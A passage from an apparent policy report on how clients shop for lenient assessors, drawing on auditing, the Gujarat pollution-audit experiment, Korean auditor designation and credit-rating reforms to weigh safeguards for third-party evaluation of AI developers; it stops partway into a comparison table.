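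Ebix's shares fell by about 40% on the next trading day, according to a release on Business Wire. That same day, RSM (2021) wrote to the SEC that it "agrees, and does not agree" with the company's statements, and it insisted that there had been a real disagreement over the $30 million. Ebix's *Form 8-K/A* (2021), an amendment to the original filing, made the letter public a day later. Ebix disputed parts of RSM's resignation letter and pointed out that the gift-card business had earned less than $1.4 million in operating income that year.

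Investors therefore learned within eight days what the auditor had objected to and that the company described it differently, but they still did not know whether the transactions were sound. Despite the publicity, Ebix announced on March 8, three weeks after the resignation, that it had hired another firm, KG Somani.

Something similar happened at Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI. Its shares fell 33% in a day in October 2024 after it disclosed that Ernst & Young (EY) had quit mid-audit, according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*. EY had raised concerns about transparency and internal controls that July. Fortune (2024) reports that the company hired BDO less than three weeks after the announcement. Both cases show that even a disastrous announcement may not stop another firm from taking the job. They don't show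 opinion shopping, because both auditors chose to leave and a listed company has to replace an auditor that quits.

Lennox cites an early study by Smith and Nichols in which share prices also fell when companies disclosed disagreements with a departing auditor. Managers who own shares therefore have some reason to avoid a public quarrel. But the disclosure rules were already in force in the late 1990s, when Lennox found that some companies were getting milder opinions by changing auditors. The practice might have been more common without them.

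The rules don't require a company to explain why it dismissed its auditor, and a company that keeps a lenient auditor has nothing to announce. Cooley notes that a material weakness in internal controls is a reportable event but a "significant deficiency" may not be. A company that persuades its auditor to choose the milder label can therefore keep the flaw out of both the audit opinion and the announcement.

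### Asking another auditor first

A client can also consult a new auditor before it dismisses the old one. If it then hires that auditor, Item 304 requires it to disclose any advice the auditor gave in the past two years, about a particular transaction or the opinion it might give, that was an important factor in the client's decision on the matter. When it moved from Deloitte to EY in 2023, Super Micro Computer (2023) declared that nobody had consulted EY on its behalf about such matters. Most companies make this statement routinely, but it has some value because a false one misleads investors.

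The disclosure rule does not apply if the company keeps its current auditor, so managers could seek a milder view from another firm and use it to pressure their own auditor without announcing anything. The accounting profession has had its own rule for this situation since 1986. Before advising another auditor's client on a specific accounting question, an accountant must ask the client's permission to consult that auditor, and then find out the facts and whether there is a dispute. This makes it harder for managers to give the second firm a more convenient version of the facts, and it alerts the current auditor that managers are looking elsewhere. In 2002 the profession also banned written reports on hypothetical transactions, which managers could have used to get an answer without revealing the real ones.

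Before accepting the job, a new auditor must also ask the old one about the managers' honesty, any disagreements, and the reasons for the change of auditor. The client can refuse to allow this conversation, but a refusal is a warning sign.

Accountants can follow all of these standards and still disagree honestly. A partner can also build a reputation for flexibility without giving an opinion on a specific question. Researchers have little evidence on whether the standards reduce shopping, because conversations between accounting firms seldom become public. AI evaluators could adopt the same practice without waiting for a law, if the developer's contract with its previous evaluator let that evaluator answer questions.

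### Giving the choice to independent directors

Managers have the most to fear from an unfavourable opinion on their work. An audit committee can move the choice of auditor from them to directors who do not run the company. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, but managers should have less influence over the choice.

The best evidence that audit committees can protect a strict auditor comes from a 2003 study by Joseph Carcello and Terry Neal of companies that had just received a new going-concern warning from one of the largest accounting firms. Auditors were less likely to lose the client when more of the committee's members were independent of management, when members had more experience on other boards, and when they owned fewer shares in the company. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* reports that the study also found signs of successful shopping.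 Warned companies that dismissed their auditors were more likely to get a clean opinion the next year if more committee members had ties to the company. These are correlations, and companies with honest managers may be more willing to appoint independent directors.

In 684 American auditor dismissals, Lennox found that the committees were much less likely to approve the ones he attributed to shopping. A missing approval could mean that the committee had objected or that nobody had asked it. Lennox used the number of meetings to tell these apart. Committees met more often than usual in a year when the company dismissed its auditor, presumably in part to discuss the change. After adjusting for company size, he found that they met about as often when the dismissal looked like shopping as when it did not, so he concluded that they had objected.

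These auditors were dismissed despite the committee members' objections, and some of the objectors left too. Independent members were more likely to leave the committee when, by Lennox's estimate, it had disapproved of the dismissal. There was no significant pattern among members with ties to management or directors who were not on the committee. The independent members may have resigned in protest, or managers may have pushed them out. In a review of the study, Vinten (2003), in *Opinion Shopping and the Role of Audit Committees*, calls the findings "deeply disturbing" and doubts that rules about company boards can overcome managers' temptations.

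That reading is too gloomy, because the study includes only dismissals that went ahead. If a committee talked managers out of dismissing a strict auditor, the company had no dismissal to announce, so the study missed the committee's success. But since Lennox in effect counted every dismissal after an unfavourable opinion as shopping, his results show only that committees were more reluctant to approve the dismissal of auditors who had recently delivered bad news, whatever the managers' motives. Shopping accounted for about 30% of dismissals at companies without a committee and 14% at companies with one, but this difference disappeared after he allowed for company size.

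The Sarbanes-Oxley Act went beyond a right to object and put committees in charge of hiring the auditor. This should make it harder for managers to overrule the committee, but the studies of distressed companies described earlier still found shopping after 2002. One reason may be that directors rely on managers for information. In 2013, Krista Fiolleau and colleagues described how one large company chose a new auditor. The committee had formal responsibility, but managers strongly influenced the process, and the competing firms worked hard to please them.

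### Making the client change auditors

Lennox suggested another limit on managers, a ban on changing auditors late in the financial year, when dismissals look most like opinion shopping. But companies shopping for an opinion could dismiss their auditors earlier, and the rule would need an exception for auditors who resign.

Rotation rules deal with the opposite problem, the client that keeps a lenient auditor for decades. In the United States, the partner who leads an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. The European Union allows partners seven years and, since 2016, has also limited listed companies, banks and insurers to ten years with the same firm by default. Member states can extend this to as many as 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms share the audit. The old firm then cannot audit the company again for four years.

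Rotation could make audits stricter because an auditor who must leave anyway has less to lose by annoying the client. Italy has required listed companies to rotate audit firms since 1975, for most of that time after three three-year terms. In 2016, Mara Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta found that companies' accounts were more cautious in the auditor's last term, when it could not be reappointed, than in the first two. This is consistent with the hope of keeping a client making auditors lenient. But an auditor in its seventh year also knows the client better than one in its second, and that alone could make it more demanding.

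The main drawback of rotation is that the company loses the departing auditor's knowledge. In a separate 2015 study of Italy, Cameran and other colleagues found that new auditors worked about 17% more hours in their first year but charged about 16% less than normal. They later raised their fees by more than the discount. Despite the extra hours, the quality of companies' reported profits was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. A company that changes auditors every nine years would spend a third of its time in this weaker period.

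In 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator that Sarbanes-Oxley created, asked for comments on requiring rotation. Companies and accounting firms objected strongly. In 2013 the House of Representatives voted by 321 to 62 to forbid such a rule, and the PCAOB dropped the idea that year. One objection was that rotation could make shopping worse. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* quotes a former head of Deloitte, who warned that companies could "disguise opinion shopping" by presenting a voluntary change as a compulsory one. Deloitte had long-standing clients to lose, but the objection is a good one, because investors would take less notice of a change if every company had to make one, and the company could still pick the most lenient firm.

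Rotation would work better with a fixed term that the client could not end early. European law goes partway by letting companies dismiss an auditor only on proper grounds, which exclude disagreements about accounting or audit procedures. But a company can usually find another reason or wait for the auditor's appointment to end.

Rotation would be difficult for AI developers because there are few evaluators, and they need time to learn an unfamiliar system. A developer required to replace METR every few years might have to choose a less capable team.

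### Inspecting the auditors

A client gains most from an auditor that does not look very hard. The PCAOB tries to find such auditors by examining audit firms' working papers. It inspects firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and most others at least once every three years.

Inspectors often find poor audit work. According to *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, inspectors concluded that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion on internal controls in 15% of the audits examined over one three-year period. In a 2014 international survey of regulators, 24% of the audits reviewed for their testing of controls had at least one deficiency, compared with 6% of those reviewed for going-concern judgements. Inspectors tend to pick risky audits, so these figures overstate how common the problems are among all audits.

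The most convincing test of whether inspection helps comes from foreign companies that list their shares in the United States but use an auditor at home. Some governments long refused to let in inspectors from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern opinions and reported more material weaknesses, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. These differences did not exist before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the open countries simply had better auditors.

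In the United States, more than 600 small firms stopped auditing listed companies after Sarbanes-Oxley. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that these firms had tended to be worse auditors than those that stayed, and that their former clients were more likely to receive going-concern opinions from the next auditor. A company looking for a lenient auditor therefore had fewer to choose from. DeFond and Lennox's 2017 study suggests that auditors also became more willing to give adverse opinions on internal controls after inspectors criticised their audits of those controls.

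Inspection can also hurt the clients of a bad auditor. *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the PCAOB moved to revoke the registration of 97 audit firms, the largest mass revocation in its history. Under the SEC's rules, a company generally cannot use reports from a firm that has lost its registration in new filings, and has to pay another firm to audit the same accounts again. A company thinking of hiring the most lenient small firm has to consider that risk.

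None of this shows inspectors why a client chose its auditor. They check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence, so an audit firm can pass the inspection and still take the milder view whenever the standards leave room for judgement. Accordingly, the evidence that inspections reduce shopping is weaker. In the studies described earlier, shopping by distressed companies fell only temporarily after inspections began, and companies shopped for internal-control opinions while the PCAOB was inspecting the firms that issued them.

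### Banning some fees and services

The crudest way to get a favourable opinion is to pay the assessor only for giving one. The SEC's independence rule (*Qualifications of accountants*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2021) forbids auditors to do any work for an audit client for a contingent fee, including work other than the audit. Hardly any researchers have measured the ban's effect, because there are few modern auditors without such a ban to compare. The case for it rests mainly on common sense and on trades such as tax shelters, where the law firm was apparently paid when a sale went through.

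The ban does not remove the reward for keeping a client happy. The fee for this year's audit is fixed, but the auditor's total income from the client still depends on what it writes. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a client it would otherwise keep for eight more years. If a going-concern warning raises the chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points, the warning costs the auditor about $320,000 in expected profit.

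Consulting fees make a client even more valuable to its auditor. In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Sarbanes-Oxley banned auditors from selling their audit clients several services, such as bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial computer systems. Auditors could still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approved it, though the PCAOB later stopped them from promoting aggressive tax schemes to audit clients. The European Union also limits fees for permitted consulting to 70% of the average audit fee.

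The evidence that consulting made auditors' opinions more favourable is mixed. In 2002 Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that paid their auditors more for other services, but other researchers disputed the result. The same year, DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found no link between these fees and the chance that a distressed company received a going-concern warning. They suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and of losing a good reputation outweighed the extra income. The service bans still have a second justification, that an auditor should not have to judge its own work. An evaluator that helped a developer design its safeguards and then tested them would be in that position, whatever its fee.

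### Making assessors liable

An auditor that would lose $320,000 by giving a warning has less reason to omit it if investors can sue. The auditor would break even if omitting the warning added a 2% risk of a $16 million judgment. Liability therefore works against every form of opinion shopping that depends on the assessor's wish to keep the client. It also gives the assessor a reason to turn away clients that come to it after quarrelling with a stricter assessor.

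The strength of this incentive depends on who can sue and what they have to prove. American courts have been reluctant to make auditors pay everyone who relied on a careless report, ever since a New York court in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) feared that the liability would have no limit. But investors who buy newly offered shares can sue over a serious error in the audited accounts without showing that the auditor meant to deceive anyone, and the auditor has to prove that it investigated properly. For ordinary annual reports, investors generally have to show that the auditor knew about the error or was reckless.

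Ramgopal Venkataraman, Joseph Weber and Michael Willenborg used this difference in 2008 to study companies selling shares to the public for the first time. Companies reported profits more cautiously in the audited accounts used for the offering than in later ones, and audit fees were higher. Companies also change in other ways after they go public, so liability may not be the only cause. A change in the law also suggests that liability matters. Congress made it harder to sue auditors in 1995, and Marshall Geiger and Raghunandan found in 2001 that auditors had since become less likely to warn about companies that later went bankrupt.

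Too much liability can also make assessors raise more false alarms. In 2010, Congress made it easier to sue credit-rating agencies. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found in 2015 that the agencies then gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and that investors learned less from their downgrades. The agencies also refused to let issuers quote their ratings in some offering documents, where the agencies could have been held liable for them, so the SEC had to suspend a disclosure requirement to keep part of the bond market working.

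A client might try to remove the threat of liability by promising to pay any damages the assessor owes. The SEC has long viewed such a promise as calling an auditor's independence into question. A client could instead choose an assessor with little to lose. A non-profit evaluator with 20 staff could not pay a $16 million judgment, so the threat of one would affect it less than it would affect a large accounting firm. Requiring the evaluator to carry insurance could fix this, but an insurer might refuse to cover work as uncertain as testing a frontier model, or charge more than a small evaluator could afford.

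### How strong is the evidence?

A measure can improve audits without doing much to reduce opinion shopping. Suppose a strict auditor passes 20% of failing companies and a lenient one passes 50%. If inspections lower both figures by ten percentage points, investors get better warnings whichever auditor a company uses. But a failing company can still raise its chance of passing by 30 percentage points by switching from the strict auditor to the lenient one.

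| Measure | Evidence that it improves audits | Evidence that it reduces shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Public inspection | Strong | Weak: shopping fell for a time, then returned |
| Liability | Moderate, but with a risk of more false alarms | No direct evidence |
| Independent audit committees | Moderate, mostly correlations | Moderate, and the most direct available |
| Rotation of firms | Mixed: accounts are worse in the early years | Weak: auditors may be stricter in their last term |
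| Disclosure of auditor changes | Little | Weak: investors punish disputes, but shopping continued |
| Bans on fees and services | Mixed for consulting, hardly tested for contingent fees | No direct evidence |

The evidence for improving audit quality is strongest for inspection, because Lamoreaux could compare similar auditors with and without it, before and after it began. The evidence for liability is next strongest, since researchers found changes in the expected direction in more than one setting. For reducing opinion shopping, the evidence is strongest for audit committees, because two studies, one by Lennox and one by Carcello and Neal, examined the decision to dismiss an auditor. But neither study could show how many companies would have shopped successfully if their committees had been weaker.

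The table omits the standards on second opinions because there is too little evidence to rank them. Disclosure ranks low as a deterrent, but nearly all the research on shopping depends on it. Without the announcements, Lennox could not have told dismissals from resignations or known which ones the audit committees had approved.

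## What happens when someone else chooses or pays the assessor?

Heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must send the regulator an environmental audit every year, and for a long time each factory hired and paid its own auditor. In 2009 and 2010, four economists working with the regulator took the choice of auditor away from about half the factories in two regions. They picked the factories at random, so their experiment is the best available evidence on what happens when a client can no longer shop for its assessor.

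### The old system in Gujarat

The Gujarat High Court ordered the audits in 1996 because government inspections had failed to control pollution. An auditor visited each factory three times a year, measured what came out of its chimneys and drains, and reported to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a certificate, which the board renewed every two years and could withdraw for false reports. An audit firm could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row.

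Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. A factory could look for an auditor who would write a favourable report, and an auditor known to be lenient could expect more work.

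### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile mills. The researchers left 240 under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. They paid auditors from a common fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees. This covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
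3. They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they paid for accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

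Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for dust and soot, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An auditor inventing a reading would naturally choose one that met the limit but wasn't low enough to look suspicious.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors still reported false readings, even though a college might check them.

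Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported compliant readings 18 percentage points less often at factories under the new system than at the others. The same firms were stricter when the client had less power over them, so the improvement did not depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones.

This result probably overstates how much the same changes would help when assessors are honest. Many of the Gujarat auditors were apparently making up their readings, whereas a developer that shops among honest evaluators benefits from real differences in judgement. Assigning evaluators at random would stop the developer from exploiting those differences, but the evaluators would still disagree.

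### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, a 28% reduction according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

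The regulator's enforcement practices probably explain this pattern. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit.

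The size of the reduction in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the reduction, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because other samples from the same factories were also very dirty. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300.

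### Which change did the work?

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every factory in the new system got all the changes and there were too few factories to test them separately. An AI regulator that copied only the random assignment could not count on an 80% reduction in false reports.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and still invented the readings. If factories had kept the right to choose, lenient auditors would still have won more clients, even with some risk of a repeat measurement. An assigned auditor who earned only 24,000 rupees could not have afforded to do the work properly.

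There is some separate evidence for accuracy pay. When it began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the old system. But the researchers introduced accuracy pay for all the auditors in the new system at once, so another change at the same time could have contributed.

When customers choose their assessor, assessors can compete by being lenient, even if the state licenses them and regulates their prices. In New York State, drivers can take their cars to any licensed garage for an emissions test. The state limits the fee, so garages cannot easily compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing their cars. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors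 nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

These are correlations, and garages in crowded areas may differ in other ways. But the findings make it doubtful that a fixed fee would be enough if clients could still choose their assessors. In an earlier study by Pierce and Snyder, inspectors who worked at more than one garage adjusted their pass rates to fit each one, which resembles the Gujarat result.

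### What India kept, and what it left out

The Gujarat board approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court did not allow them until 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors to factories at random, and each factory has paid a fixed fee. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the board still had not introduced repeat measurements on site four years later. Its officials instead read the audit reports, a check that would miss invented readings that looked plausible. No official explained the omission, but possible reasons, according to 3ie, include a lack of staff or money and the influence of existing auditors.

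Gujarat therefore adopted a weaker package than the one the researchers had tested. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms but continued to let factories certify their own compliance.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) introduced national rules for environmental auditors that require random assignment and bar auditors with financial ties to the company they audit. But the rules also list audits done "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company. If random assignment covers only audits ordered by the government, companies could still shop for auditors for the rest.

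The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and Mongabay India (2025) points out that they do not address conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid. It also reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant. Boards this short of staff will struggle to repeat measurements or punish the factories that fail.

### South Korea's assigned auditors

South Korea's financial regulator named auditors for companies it thought likely to manipulate their profits, typically for one to three years. The companies still paid these auditors, so Korea offers some evidence on assigning auditors without paying them from a common fund. This partial exception already existed when Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no market in which the client did not hire its own auditor.

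The evidence on this older rule is mixed. Kim and Yi (2009), in *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?*, found that companies with assigned auditors made less use of accounting estimates that can inflate profits than companies that chose their own. But an early draft of *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* found no improvement on several measures, including the hours auditors worked and how often they qualified their opinions. These comparisons are difficult because the regulator assigned auditors to companies that already looked suspicious.

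Korea extended the system after auditors missed an accounting fraud of 5.7 trillion won at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering. Under a law in force since November 2018, listed companies and some other large ones may choose their auditor for six years, and then the regulator chooses one for the next three. This rule is easier to study because when a company is assigned an auditor depends mostly on the calendar, not on whether the company looks suspicious.

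Kim and Kim link the rule to better financial reporting, with less artificial smoothing of profits from year to year, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* A study in Korean, *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과*, compared changes in audit quality at companies with and without assigned auditors and found that assignment improved quality. However, Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* reports that research commissioned by the regulator itself found no clear improvement.

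The rise in cost is clearer. Average audit fees for listed companies went from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment*. Assignment cannot explain the whole increase, because the same reform also set standard audit hours and introduced audits of internal controls. But a company that cannot leave its auditor has little power to bargain over the fee. Gujarat avoided this problem by setting a fixed fee.

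Companies also complained that audits took longer and that auditors demanded too many documents. The researchers advising the regulator suggested letting companies choose their own auditor for nine years instead of six, or shortening the period with an assigned auditor. In 2023 the regulator kept the existing rule, according to Asia Business Daily's *Periodic Auditor Appointment System '6+3' Remains Unchanged After Surgery*.

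A company can still shop for a lenient auditor during the six free years, but both it and the auditor know that an outsider will later examine accounts built on their earlier choices. That knowledge may deter some shopping even before the regulator steps in, much as the threat of a repeat measurement did in Gujarat.

### The American plan to assign credit raters

In 2010, after the financial crisis, the US Congress came close to stopping banks that issued complicated securities from choosing their own credit-rating agencies. In May the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board under the SEC, with investors in the majority, to choose the agency that gave each of these securities its first rating. The board could have used a lottery or rewarded agencies with good records, but it could not have considered the issuer's preference.

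The issuer would still have paid for the rating and could have bought others from agencies of its choice. The arrangement would have limited shopping without banning second opinions, because investors could have compared those ratings with the one from the agency the board chose.

Rating agencies and other opponents argued that investors might take the board's choice of agency as a government endorsement of the rating, and that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve. Rewarding accurate agencies would also have been difficult, since it can take years to learn which securities will default. When the House and Senate negotiated the final law, they replaced the amendment with an SEC study, after which the SEC was to set up an assignment system if it found one necessary or appropriate. In December 2012, SEC staff recommended a public discussion. The SEC held one the following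 May but did not set up an assignment system.

The SEC relied on information-sharing instead. Since 2010, an issuer that hires one agency to rate such a security has had to give other agencies access to the same information, so that they can publish unsolicited ratings. The agencies have made little use of this right, because the work is expensive and nobody pays for it. Later rules barred an agency's sales staff from taking part in its ratings. Neither measure stopped issuers from choosing which agency to hire.

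### Assigning evaluators to AI developers

A regulator could keep a list of approved AI assessors and draw one at random for each developer. The strongest objection is that there are too few qualified assessors.

Suppose six developers each need one assessment a year, and four assessors, W, X, Y and Z, can each do two, for a total of eight. But W and X also sell consulting services to developers, and a fair regulator would not let them assess their own clients.

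| Whom W and X advise | Assessors available to each developer | Total assessments possible |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 4 | 8 |
| W advises developers 1–3 and X advises developers 4–6 | 3 | 8 |
| W and X both advise all six | 2 | 4 |

In the second case, the regulator can assign W to two of X's clients and X to two of W's, and leave the remaining two developers to Y and Z. In the third case, conflicts rule out both W and X. Y and Z can assess only four developers between them, so two have to wait unless the regulator ignores the conflicts or makes Y and Z rush. The third case is a real danger because the large consulting firms that could add the most staff are also likely to do the most business with AI companies.

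Random assignment also leaves some developers with a lenient assessor. Suppose that, in the third case, Y passes 20% of inadequate systems and Z passes 50%. If a developer with an inadequate system could choose, it would choose Z and have a 50% chance of passing. A random draw reduces that chance to 35%, the average of the two. To reduce it to 20%, the regulator would have to make Z as strict as Y or remove Z from the list, which would leave even fewer assessors.

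The developer must also be unable to ask for another draw. If it could withdraw from an assessment by Y and try again, it would have a 75% chance of getting Z at least once in two draws. Assigning an assessor for several years would prevent this. It would also give the assessor time to learn how the developer's systems work, which is why Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work. But a developer with a lenient assessor would keep it for years.

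The repeat measurements used in Gujarat might be easier to copy in AI. A second team could rerun a fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model, with the same tools and computing budget. This would catch invented or careless results and need far fewer people than a second full assessment. But it would not settle whether a developer's argument for releasing the model was convincing, because that depends on judgement. The colleges that repeated the measurements in Gujarat also did not compete with the auditors they checked, whereas the only people able to check an AI evaluator's work might be its rivals or former colleagues.

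### Paying from a common fund

Developers could pay a levy into a fund that an independent board would use to hire assessors. Tech Policy Press notes that many assessors are small and can easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess. The fund would let assessors criticise one developer without losing their income. It would also give non-profits that refuse developers' money another way to pay their staff.

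The levy could be modelled on Trout's (2024) proposal for a government insurance programme, in which developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based mainly on the computing power used. Companies training the most powerful models would then pay the most, regardless of what they thought of their evaluators.

The main obstacle to paying evaluators from a common fund is secrecy. Evaluators need access to unreleased models and confidential documents, which the fund's money cannot buy. METR and Transluce already work without fees, yet Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence and OpenAI decides what Transluce may see. Developers may also be more reluctant to share secrets with an evaluator that a board picked for them, especially if it worked for a competitor the year before. A common fund would therefore have to be backed by legal rights of access for evaluators and penalties for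 those that leak what they learn.

The board could also become a client that evaluators want to please. If its budget depended on the developers' goodwill, the board might avoid evaluators that caused trouble. A levy fixed by law would reduce this danger more than voluntary contributions would.

### Testing by government

The Center for Democracy and Technology's survey of proposals includes a government body that would assess and approve AI systems before release. Requiring developers to use it would prevent them from shopping among assessors. If testing stayed voluntary, they could still decline it, as Anthropic did with the British institute.

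Speed is the most serious problem. New models arrive every few months or less, and a government body must hire specialists whom AI companies can pay much more. If it had to approve every model, a staff shortage could delay safe systems along with dangerous ones. It would then come under pressure to approve models without testing them properly. A government can require inspections without providing enough inspectors, as India's half-staffed pollution boards show.

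A government may also have its own reasons to want a favourable result. It may be a customer of the developer, or want its country's companies to stay ahead of foreign competitors. A single official tester would end opinion shopping, but every developer would benefit if that tester were lenient.

### An industry standards body

In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint body to test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN. The talks followed a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers under SEC supervision and is funded mainly by the firms it oversees.

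Such a body could use the industry's knowledge and move faster than a government agency. If all its members had to accept its tests, none could look for a milder assessor. But the body could be captured, and come to serve the companies it is supposed to control, because they would supply its money and much of its expertise and might write its standards. A developer that now has to find a lenient evaluator could instead help weaken the common standard for everyone. Supervision by a public agency would help if the agency could change the standards and had enough experts to know when it should.

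Freedman and Hadfield (2026) prefer licensed outside verifiers to a body run by the industry. They point out that the public learned of recent hacking failures involving AI models only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is a good argument for outsiders with real access, but Freedman and Hadfield are not neutral about licensing. Hadfield helped develop the idea of licensed private regulators, and Freedman leads Fathom, which has written model legislation for them. Under most of these licensing proposals, the developer would still choose its verifier.

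Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, suggested that leading AI companies, including several from China, test one another's models. Unlike most commissioned evaluators, a competitor has a reason to look hard for faults. But it could exaggerate them to delay a rival's release, and two companies that regularly tested each other could agree to be lenient. Developers would be even less willing to show their secrets to competitors than to evaluators.

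Even a strict body would need some power over what happens after a failed test. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that companies should have to fix the problems outside testers find. In Gujarat, too, pollution fell mainly at the factories the regulator was likely to punish.

### Compulsory insurance

An essay published by AI Frontiers and republished by LawAI, a research organisation, proposes requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would have to pay for covered harm, so it would lose money if it accepted a lenient safety assessment.

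Suppose a model has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm for which its developer would be liable. An insurer covering the full amount would pay an average of $20 million a year. If a lenient evaluator convinces the insurer that the chance is 1%, it will charge about $10 million a year, plus its costs and profit, and lose about $10 million a year on average. A verifier that underestimates the risk in the same way keeps its fee and may get more work.

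Developers could still shop by choosing the most optimistic insurer, which would offer the lowest price. Unlike an optimistic credit-rating agency, that insurer would have its own money at risk. Insurers might also pay for safety work that benefits several clients. LawAI compares this to fire insurance, where an insurer that covers most of a neighbourhood gains from making one house safer because a fire there could spread to the others.

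Insurers have too little data on losses from AI to know what to charge. They can estimate the risk of house fires from many years of claims, but they have no comparable history for catastrophic failures of advanced AI models. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that generative AI fails three standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. Insurers do not know how often losses will happen or how large they could be, and they cannot see how their clients use and control the technology. One faulty model could also cause losses for thousands of clients at once.

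Insurers have mostly tried to avoid the risk. American state regulators have approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS. Specialist policies that cover AI usually pay no more than $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million in cover, which would still be far too little for a catastrophe.

Low coverage limits weaken the case for relying on insurers as strict assessors. If the policy in the example paid at most $50 million, the insurer's expected annual cost would be $1 million, and underestimating the risk by half would cost it only $500,000 a year. It would have little reason to pay for a thorough evaluation, although the expected harm would still be $20 million. A law could require full coverage, but there might be no insurer willing to sell it.

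Insurers would need better evaluations of AI systems before their prices could improve safety. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re said in June 2026 that current methods of evaluating AI were not fit for underwriting, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. CSIS recommends licensing independent verifiers to give insurers the information they need. If developers chose those verifiers, insurers would face the same risk of opinion shopping as other readers of commissioned assessments. Insurers would do better to choose the verifiers themselves, since they would bear some of the cost of a mistake.

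Trout's compulsory government programme would cover disasters too large for private insurers, and experts would estimate the risks. The government could provide much higher cover than private insurers, but it would have no better record of past losses from which to set the fees. If it charged too little, taxpayers could have to pay the shortfall.

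## Which safeguards do the new AI audit rules contain?

As of December 2026, all the leading AI audit rules let developers choose their own assessors. None of them follows Gujarat in assigning assessors at random or paying them from a common fund, so they rely on weaker safeguards. The table compares an Illinois law, the proposed FRONTIER Act, and a voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September.

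| | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act bill (IVOs) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
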